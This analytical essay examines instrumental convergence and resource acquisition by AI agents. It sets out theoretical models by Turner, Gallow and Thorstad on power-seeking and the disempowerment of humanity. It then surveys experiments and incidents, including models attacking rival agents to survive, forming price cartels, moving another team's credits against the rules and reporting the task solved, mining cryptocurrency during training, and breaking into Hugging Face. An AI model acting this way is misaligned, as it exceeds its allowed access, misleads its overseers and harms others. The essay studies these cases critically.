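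In their discussion, Turner and colleagues go beyond these theorems and conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal strategies will tend to seek power "by accumulating resources", to the detriment of other agents. They write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others. Keeping options open can also be a reason to leave things alone. They suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it straight away, since breaking it would leave the robot with fewer options.

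### A boat that breaks

Turner and colleagues don't consider tools that break, but we can work out what happens from their definition of the long run. Suppose the robot starts on a jetty, where it can take a boat or leave it behind for good:

jetty → beach ⇄ forest

jetty → lake → beach

The robot can stay on the beach or in the forest as long as it likes, but it can stay on the lake only while the boat works. If the boat has a 1% chance of breaking each day and the robot can't repair or replace it, the robot gets an average of 100 days on the lake, which is a zero share of an endless future. The boat adds no long-run option, so the far-sighted theorem gives the robot no reason to take it.

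A boat that the robot can repair does add an option. Suppose a broken boat takes the robot to a workshop, where it can't stay once the repair is finished. With random rewards as before, a far-sighted robot has a power of 0.667 on the beach. On the lake, it has:

| The boat | Where the robot can spend its future | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Never breaks | Beach, forest or lake | 0.750 |
| Lasts 100 days on average, no repair | Beach or forest | 0.667 |
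| Lasts 100 days on average, one-day repair | Beach, forest, or lake with 1% of days in the workshop | 0.749 |
| Lasts 10 days on average, ten-day repair | Beach, forest, or half lake and half workshop | 0.729 |

A boat that is in the workshop for repairs half the time is therefore worth more to a far-sighted robot than a reliable one that nobody can repair. But if the workshop can burn down and nobody can rebuild it, the lake again makes no difference in the long run.

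The theorem gives no reason to refuse a boat that will break, and a robot that likes the lake may as well enjoy it. If the robot discounts the future, those days count for something. With a daily failure probability p, the share of its discounted future that it can spend on the lake is:

(1 − γ)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With p at 0.01, this is 92% when γ is 0.9, 50% when γ is 0.99 and 1% when γ is 0.9999, so an irreplaceable boat matters less to a more patient robot.

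This reasoning fails if the boat can give the robot a lasting option before it breaks. Suppose the lake has an island where the robot can live without a boat. One successful trip then adds a long-run option, so even a boat that will sink next week is worth taking. The same is true of a rocket that works once, or a weapon that permanently removes a rival.

### An agent that can break

Suppose the robot also has some chance h of breaking down for good each day, whatever it does. Every strategy then ends with a broken robot, so the beach and the forest become as temporary as the lake. All strategies have the same average reward, and the far-sighted theorem gives no reason to expect one over another.

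If a robot has probability h of breaking each day, discounts rewards by a factor of γ per day, and cares about nothing that happens after it breaks, then a reward t days from now is worth γ^t × (1 − h)^t times as much as the same reward today. The robot therefore plans as if its discount factor were γ(1 − h).

An agent with a shorter expected life holds fewer resources. The rain-forecasting agent had a discount rate of 5% and a best stock of 2,500 sensors at a decay rate of 0.05. If it also has a 5% chance of ending each year, its effective discount rate is about 10.5%. The user cost of a sensor then rises from 1 euro to 1.55, and the best stock falls to about 1,040.

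But if resources can make the agent safer, its mortality is a reason to acquire them. Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of value for every day it operates:

| Daily chance of ending (h) | Total value without discounting | Total value with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 67 |
| 0.25% | 400 | 80 |
| 0 | No limit | 100 |

Without discounting, the total doubles each time the agent halves the risk, so the agent keeps having a reason to acquire more protection unless the effort more than doubles each time. With γ at 0.99, reducing the risk below 0.25% can add at most 20 to the total, so the agent will stop sooner.

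For some goals, an agent's work still counts after the agent breaks. If an agent wants as many trees as possible to exist in a century, the trees it has already planted count in full even if it breaks tomorrow. The risk of breaking reduces only the value of what it still plans to do, which may be a reason to plant now instead of building more equipment first.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow begins by distinguishing having resources from pursuing them. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but that he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

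He then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws its desires at random, and asks what it would be rational for Sia to pursue. Sia's desires assign a number to each way the whole world could go, including what Sia itself does. The numbers are independent, have the same average for every world, and are equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. When there are n actions, an action counts as convergent if Sia's probability of choosing it is above 1/n, the probability if Sia picked blindly.

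In a single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. The same holds for two complete plans if Sia always sticks to the plan it chose. With three or more actions, those with predictable results have an advantage. An action with a certain outcome gets that outcome's score, which may be extreme, while an uncertain action gets an average of several scores. With normally distributed desires, the value of a coin toss between two outcomes varies only about 71% as much as the value of a certain outcome. The action with the certain outcome is therefore more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst.

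Gallow also finds that Sia favours choices that leave it more options later. Suppose it can take today's prize or wait for one of four others on the following days. If each of the five is equally likely to be the one it wants most, there is an 80% chance that it will wait. In many simple decisions, it also tends to keep its present desires. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, surviving, developing technology or improving itself.

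A preference for more choices doesn't amount to a preference for survival. If Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again, it will more often play, since most of its possible plans begin with playing. The preference also doesn't clearly favour removing humans. Gallow points out that a future without them might offer fewer choices, because other agents tend to force more decisions.

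He gives a simple case where gathering resources is a mistake. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the milk. One objection is that a superintelligence could acquire resources at little cost. He replies that this assumes something about the agent's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. His reply is good for an agent in a hurry but weaker for one whose goal depends only on the final result, because faster technology will lower that agent's costs whatever result it wants.

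A commenter on an earlier draft Gallow had posted objected that none of his models include an action like acquiring resources or technology. The result that any two particular plans are equally likely to be preferred doesn't settle whether plans that begin by gathering resources are more likely to be best. Almost all the best plans could still begin that way.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose an agent has four days on a straight road with a marker at every kilometre. Each day it can travel up to 1 kilometre or work on a vehicle, and each day of work triples the distance it can travel per day. It cares only about which marker it reaches in the end:

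| Days spent on the vehicle | Farthest marker in reach | Number of markers in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 2 | 18 | 37 |
| 3 | 27 | 55 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

If the agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the 55 markers, there is an 84% chance that it is out of reach without a vehicle. Most agents therefore have a reason to start building, even though no marker is more likely than another to be the favourite. The commenter was right that Gallow's result doesn't exclude this kind of convergence. But no agent has a reason to spend all four days building, and only a third of agents need to build for three days.

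Gallow answered that two biases work against each other, and he didn't know which was stronger. More plans begin with a move that opens up further choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. The road example involves no chance. If the vehicle could break down halfway, the outcomes of driving would be less predictable, and by Gallow's result about certainty, a random agent would be somewhat less likely to choose a plan that involved driving.

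### Three claims about pursuit

Even if most agents gather some resources, they may not take enough to harm anyone. Thorstad distinguishes three claims:

1. **Goal Realization.** Some things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more achievable in a wide range of situations.
2. **Goal Pursuit.** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.** They would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

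Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Omohundro's chess robot would rob one because it values only winning at chess.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and acquisition without limit can each occur without the other. An agent could disempower humanity to meet a large but finite need, while another could keep acquiring resources forever in distant galaxies and leave the Earth alone.

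Thorstad (2024) accepts Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that an agent with no concern for people would strip the region they live in of its resources. He finds this unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. But the argument about AI is meant to cover many kinds of agents, including those that care about people. For those agents, the model shows only that they will sometimes accept a loss in one region for a larger gain elsewhere. Most decision-makers do this, and it is dangerous only if the losses are enormous.

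Thorstad suggests several ways to prevent such extreme trade-offs, including risk aversion, limits on how much utility an agent can get, and rules against certain acts. The agent could also estimate the probability q that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic. It could then multiply the act's utility by q or q², or ignore any act for which q is too low.

Some of these options handle large gains better than others. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 40 with q at 0.99, and a dangerous one is worth 1,000 with q at 0.05. Multiplying by q gives 39.6 for the harmless plan and 50 for the dangerous one, so the agent chooses the dangerous plan. Multiplying by q² gives 39.2 and 2.5, so it chooses the harmless one. But if the dangerous plan is worth 100,000, it scores 250 and the agent chooses it again. Only a cut-off excludes the dangerous plan however much it is worth, and only if the agent's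 estimate of q is accurate.

Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on Turner and colleagues. He argues that their theorems concern options and shutdown, and that they offer little argument for extending these results to resources and human disempowerment. He also objects to counting rearranged reward functions, because an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old woman across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values would favour a crime, but adding more crimes to the list of options doesn't make a decent person likely to commit one.

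Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that designers may be more likely to specify some rearrangements than others and usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad reports that Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later speculated that different reward settings in training would give agents different internal goals, most of which would lead to power-seeking.

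The disagreement is largely about how training goes wrong. The number of bad rearrangements matters a great deal if errors are like a random shuffle, but hardly matters if they produce goals close to the intended one. Thorstad expects errors to produce close goals, partly because the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands what people want, but weaker evidence about what a system would do in the middle of a long task, when the harm is less obvious than in his question.

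### How much different goals ask for

Thorstad calls one kind of dangerous misalignment *rapid swamping*. The agent gives some weight to people but values another goal so much that an achievable amount of success at it outweighs their disempowerment. Whether this can happen depends on how the goal's value grows with resources.

Suppose the resources are machines, and K is the number the agent holds. Four goals might value them as follows:

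- **Linear:** 1.20 × K a year, like paperclips from identical machines.
- **Diminishing:** 100√K a year, like the rain forecasts from the sensors. The total has no upper limit.
- **Bounded:** 5,000 × (1 − e^(−K/1,000)) a year. Each machine adds something, but the total never reaches 5,000.
- **Satisficing:** The agent accepts any plan that gives it at least a 99% chance of having 500 working machines.

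The best stock depends on the user cost, which rises with the decay rate. If the machines never fail at random, the numbers are:

| User cost per year | Linear | Diminishing | Bounded | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0 | 400 | 693 | At least 500 |
| 1.00 | No limit | 2,500 | 1,609 | At least 500 |
| 0.10 | No limit | 250,000 | 3,912 | At least 500 |
| 0.01 | No limit | 25,000,000 | 6,215 | At least 500 |

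When the user cost falls from 1.00 to 0.01, the diminishing goal calls for 10,000 times as many machines, but the bounded goal calls for less than four times as many. Bostrom's forecast that acquisition will keep getting easier therefore has very different consequences for agents with these two goals. The agent in his example that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has a bounded goal, because the most it can achieve is certainty that it has 32.

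When machines decay faster, every agent moves up the table. The linear goal still calls for machines without limit, but only while the user cost is below 1.20.

Random failure has a different effect. Suppose each machine is out of order with probability p at any given time, independently of the others, and the user cost stays at 1.00:

| Chance that a machine is out of order (p) | Linear | Diminishing | Bounded | Satisficing |
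|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 2,500 | 1,609 | At least 500 |
| 10% | No limit | 2,250 | 1,671 | At least 575 |
| 50% | 0 | 1,250 | 1,833 | At least 1,076 |

When machines are unreliable, an agent with a linear or diminishing goal does best with fewer machines or none at all, because each one produces less for the same cost. A satisficing agent needs more machines to be sure that enough are working. An agent with a bounded goal also does best with more, but only if machines are cheap. A user cost of 2.50 is too high, and a 10% failure rate then lowers the agent's best stock from 693 to about 653.

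Suppose the agent can get reliable machines only by disempowering humanity, which it counts as a loss of 10,000 a year. With the linear goal and a user cost of 1.00, it gains 0.20 a year per machine, so its gain exceeds the loss if it has more than 50,000 machines. With the diminishing goal, its best possible gain is 2,500 divided by the user cost. That exceeds 10,000 only if the user cost is below 0.25, so the agent might leave people alone until its technology improves. With the bounded goal, the gain can never exceed the loss, because total value stays below 5,000.

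A bounded goal protects people only if the agent counts harm to them as a large enough loss. If the agent gives them no weight, the goal still justifies taking the resources needed for 1,609 machines, no matter who owns them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warned that a satisficing agent isn't guaranteed to spare people either.

An agent can also come to want a resource for its own sake. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and also developed a goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He thinks this agent is too simple for us to learn much from it about advanced systems. But an agent with such a goal would want more keys even if it ran out of chests, and diminishing returns from opening chests would give it no reason to stop collecting them.

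## What AI agents have done with resources so far

The agent that hoarded keys learned to do so in a simple game. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of energy supplies, shops, budgets and servers, and recorded what the models took. Each model works as an agent, meaning that a program calls it repeatedly, shows it the latest results and carries out the actions it chooses.

To interpret why an agent takes resources, we need to know what led it to do so. It is unsurprising that a model makes money when a developer instructs it to. Training can also reward a model for acquiring resources, and some models take resources that nobody asked them to take. In each case, we can check whether the task needed the resource, whether the agent took more than the task needed, and whether it took less when holding the resource was a burden.

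### Energy that runs down

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models from OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for resources on a grid. An agent loses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays put, gains 50 when it reaches an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the basic set-up, the researchers described the rules but gave the agents no goal, not even survival.

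In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. An agent that stands still lasts about 20 steps, and killing the other roughly doubles that. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and the two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials.

These agents took what they needed to stay alive a little longer, which isn't hoarding. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, similarly counts an attack as self-preservation if the attacker needs the resources to survive, and as power-seeking if it already has enough.

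When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%. They suggest that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect genuine survival instincts, since it mostly disappears when the model is told it is playing a game. It seems at least as likely that the model acts out whatever story the prompt suggests. All the attack rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's drop from five attacks to one is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

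In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a poison zone and warned that the poison would kill them. Four of the eight models obeyed only a third of the time, although three of those four always obeyed when the path was safe. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this well, because the only route to the treasure led through the poison, so turning back couldn't help an agent complete its task. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned survival habits from human writing.

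When energy was plentiful, the models differed in how much they did to get more. Agents based on GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty and the population had reached its limit. Those based on GPT-4o kept exploring, although moving uses twice as much energy as staying put. In a separate test of GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced soon after they reached the required 150 units, but some saved up much more first. One prompt printed in the paper went to an agent with 343 units and ten energy sources in view. The agent could have gained 46 units by walking two steps, but it stayed where it was.

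These results don't show how agents respond to decay, because the energy an agent loses doesn't grow with the amount it holds. The agent with 343 units loses 1 or 2 units per step, the same as an agent with 20.

### Instructions to make money

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has models run simulated vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate the machine. The agent orders products from suppliers by email, sets prices and sends a helper program to restock the machine. Its score is its cash plus what it paid for its unsold products.

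The models were assigned to make money here, so the results measure how well they can do it, not whether they would do it unasked. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But on average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended, while the daily fee continued. In its shortest run, Sonnet tried to stock products that hadn't arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the fee was still coming out of its account.

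In its best run, Sonnet took more than it needed. It piled up products in storage, and when the machine ran low it ordered more instead of using what it had. The run ended with no more than $500 in cash, so at least $1,700 of its net worth was in unsold products or in money still inside the machine. Backlund and Petersson see this as a degree of mismanagement, but extra stock had almost no user cost under the scoring, because the fee is the same whether the storage is empty or full and every unsold can counts at the price the agent paid for it.

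The second version of the test is stricter about unsold stock. It lasts a simulated year, and according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, only the final bank balance counts, so stock left at the end is worth nothing. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers and delays among the changes, both of which give an agent some reason to keep spare stock. Average scores have risen quickly, from just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, as Futurism reported, to $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, according to TechFeed. However, a final balance doesn't show how much stock the agent held during the year.

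In *AutoVend* (2026), one agent manages 20 machines from a shared warehouse and pays for a site visit each time it restocks one. Four of the five models did worse than a rule-based inventory-control program. This suggests that most of them handled the cost of restocking badly, though the overall result doesn't show whether they held too much stock or too little.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. The programmer Willison quotes another part of the instructions in *Project Vend*, which said that the inventory had room for about 30 of each product and that orders shouldn't be much larger. An agent that keeps its stock small under these instructions may only be following them, so its small stock doesn't show that it weighed the cost of storage.

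An instruction to make money can also lead a model to pursue instrumental goals that nobody mentioned. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The task didn't require this, but controlling a rival's supplies would have helped the model make money.

Andon Labs had seen similar behaviour in several, but not all, earlier Claude models. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors and also did worse on the benchmark. Seeking power may be profitable in this simulation, but the models differ in many other ways that could explain the difference in performance.

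Models can also compete at the same location. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its two rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200. Opus 5 ended with roughly $4,000 less than it averaged alone, but one round isn't enough to tell how much of that difference competition caused.

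### Taking more than the task requires

To find out whether models acquire resources unasked, researchers have to give them a task they can complete without doing so. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as system administrators on an isolated Linux computer. Each run consisted of ten ordinary tasks, such as creating a user account with limited access. An AI judge then looked for actions the tasks didn't require, including hoarding resources, exploring the network and collecting unnecessary data.

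The judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks for power-seeking of any kind, and human reviewers agreed on 40 of them, or 1.4% of all completed tasks. The seven models' average score for resource acquisition was 0.87%. GPT-5 mini scored 3.7%, and the other six averaged about 0.4%. To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with explicit instructions to acquire extra privileges and expand its work beyond its tasks. The judge flagged all 40 of those runs.

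Unprompted acquisition was therefore rare in this setting, but the agents had little reason to acquire much. As with Sunehag's coding agent and its index, building up resources is worthwhile only if enough work lies ahead, and these agents had ten short tasks. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short a sequence for instrumental convergence to appear. They also found that power-seeking was more common in longer tasks, with a rate of 8.7% in tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in tasks that took five or fewer. Some of the power-seeking may have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall rate, partly because it started on later tasks before anyone had assigned them.

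Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested how the usefulness of a resource affects whether an agent takes it. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In three tasks, the shortcut provides resources: moving cloud credits from another team's budget, submitting a computing job under an account with a larger quota, or drawing on a restricted reserve of tokens. The shortcuts in the other four involve tampering with controls or leaving hidden notes for later sessions.

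Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of these, or 5.1%. The results for five of the conditions were:

| Condition | Shortcuts taken, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Forbidden, official procedure works, task described as critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
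| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |

Blocking the official procedure made shortcuts about nine times as common, while telling a model that the task was critical made no difference. The models almost never took the shortcut when it was allowed but didn't help. A model that collected things whenever it was allowed to would be expected to take it more often. These figures combine all seven tasks, so they don't measure resource acquisition alone, but three tasks, including the budget task, accounted for 73 of the 86 cases.

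In one version of the budget task, the official steps leave the agent's team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, broke the rules by moving exactly the 500 credits it needed from the other team, then recorded the problem as solved. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The credits didn't expire or need upkeep, so the example doesn't show whether either would have affected what the agents did.

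Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. In a small follow-up, the researchers retested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts and blocked the official procedure. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: reminding the models to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, giving them an accepted way to file such a report, and making the rules in the prompt clearer. In one run with the clearer rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a transfer because the rules banned it, then reclassified the other team's credits as internal and moved them again.

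InstrumentalEval, an earlier benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025, also tests whether language models pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class it as narrow and only moderately realistic. They also caution that their own tasks are short and simplified, and that a model's actions don't reveal its motives.

### Incidents outside the tests

The clearest documented case of an agent taking resources it had no use for appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), in which the developers of ROME, a language-model agent for programming and similar work, describe its training. A firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attack, but when they compared the times with their training records, they found that the agent's own actions had caused the traffic. ROME had used some of its assigned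 graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a remote connection to an outside computer.

None of the agent's tasks required mining, so any amount was more than it needed. The developers don't say how much computing power it diverted or how much it earned. The mining raised their costs and slowed the training, but nothing in their account suggests that this put the agent at a disadvantage, for example by lowering its score. The case therefore gives no evidence about how the agent would respond to such a disadvantage.

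The cause of the behaviour is also unclear, because there is only a single account of it, which doesn't include the agent's reasoning. The agent was being trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. No prompt asked for mining, and the developers call such behaviour an instrumental side effect of letting the agent use tools during this training. But money would help the agent with its programming tasks only if it could buy something useful, and the developers don't describe any plan to do that. The agent may instead have been repeating something it had learned from text about cryptocurrency.

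In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Information is a resource too, and this information might have helped the agents pass the test, though their assigned tasks didn't call for it. The case is more like the 500 credits than the cryptocurrency because the agents sought something specific that could help with an immediate goal. Their need was limited, but the harm wasn't small, because they broke into another company's systems to meet it. The finding doesn't show whether they would have stopped once they understood the scorer. It also doesn't show how they would handle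 a resource that needs upkeep, since information usually takes very little to keep.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to vary how fast an AI agent's resources decay, or how often they fail, and measure how much the agent then acquires. Masumori and Ikegami kept their energy costs fixed. Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with several settings, but used the same $2 fee throughout their main comparison of models.

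A small change to Masumori and Ikegami's simulation would make each agent lose a share of its stored energy at every step. An agent that reached a new source on every move would gain a net 48 units per step before this loss. If it lost 1% of its store each step, it could build up about 4,800 units. At 20%, it could build up only about 240, and the agent with 343 units would lose about 69 of them in a single step.

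The researchers would also have to give the agents a specific goal, such as staying alive for 200 steps or delivering a certain amount of energy at the end, because otherwise no amount of stored energy would be the right one. An agent that weighs the drawbacks of storing energy would normally keep a smaller store when energy leaks faster and a larger one when energy sources sometimes fail. A model that gathered the same amount in every version would probably be following a habit, perhaps learned from stories about survival.
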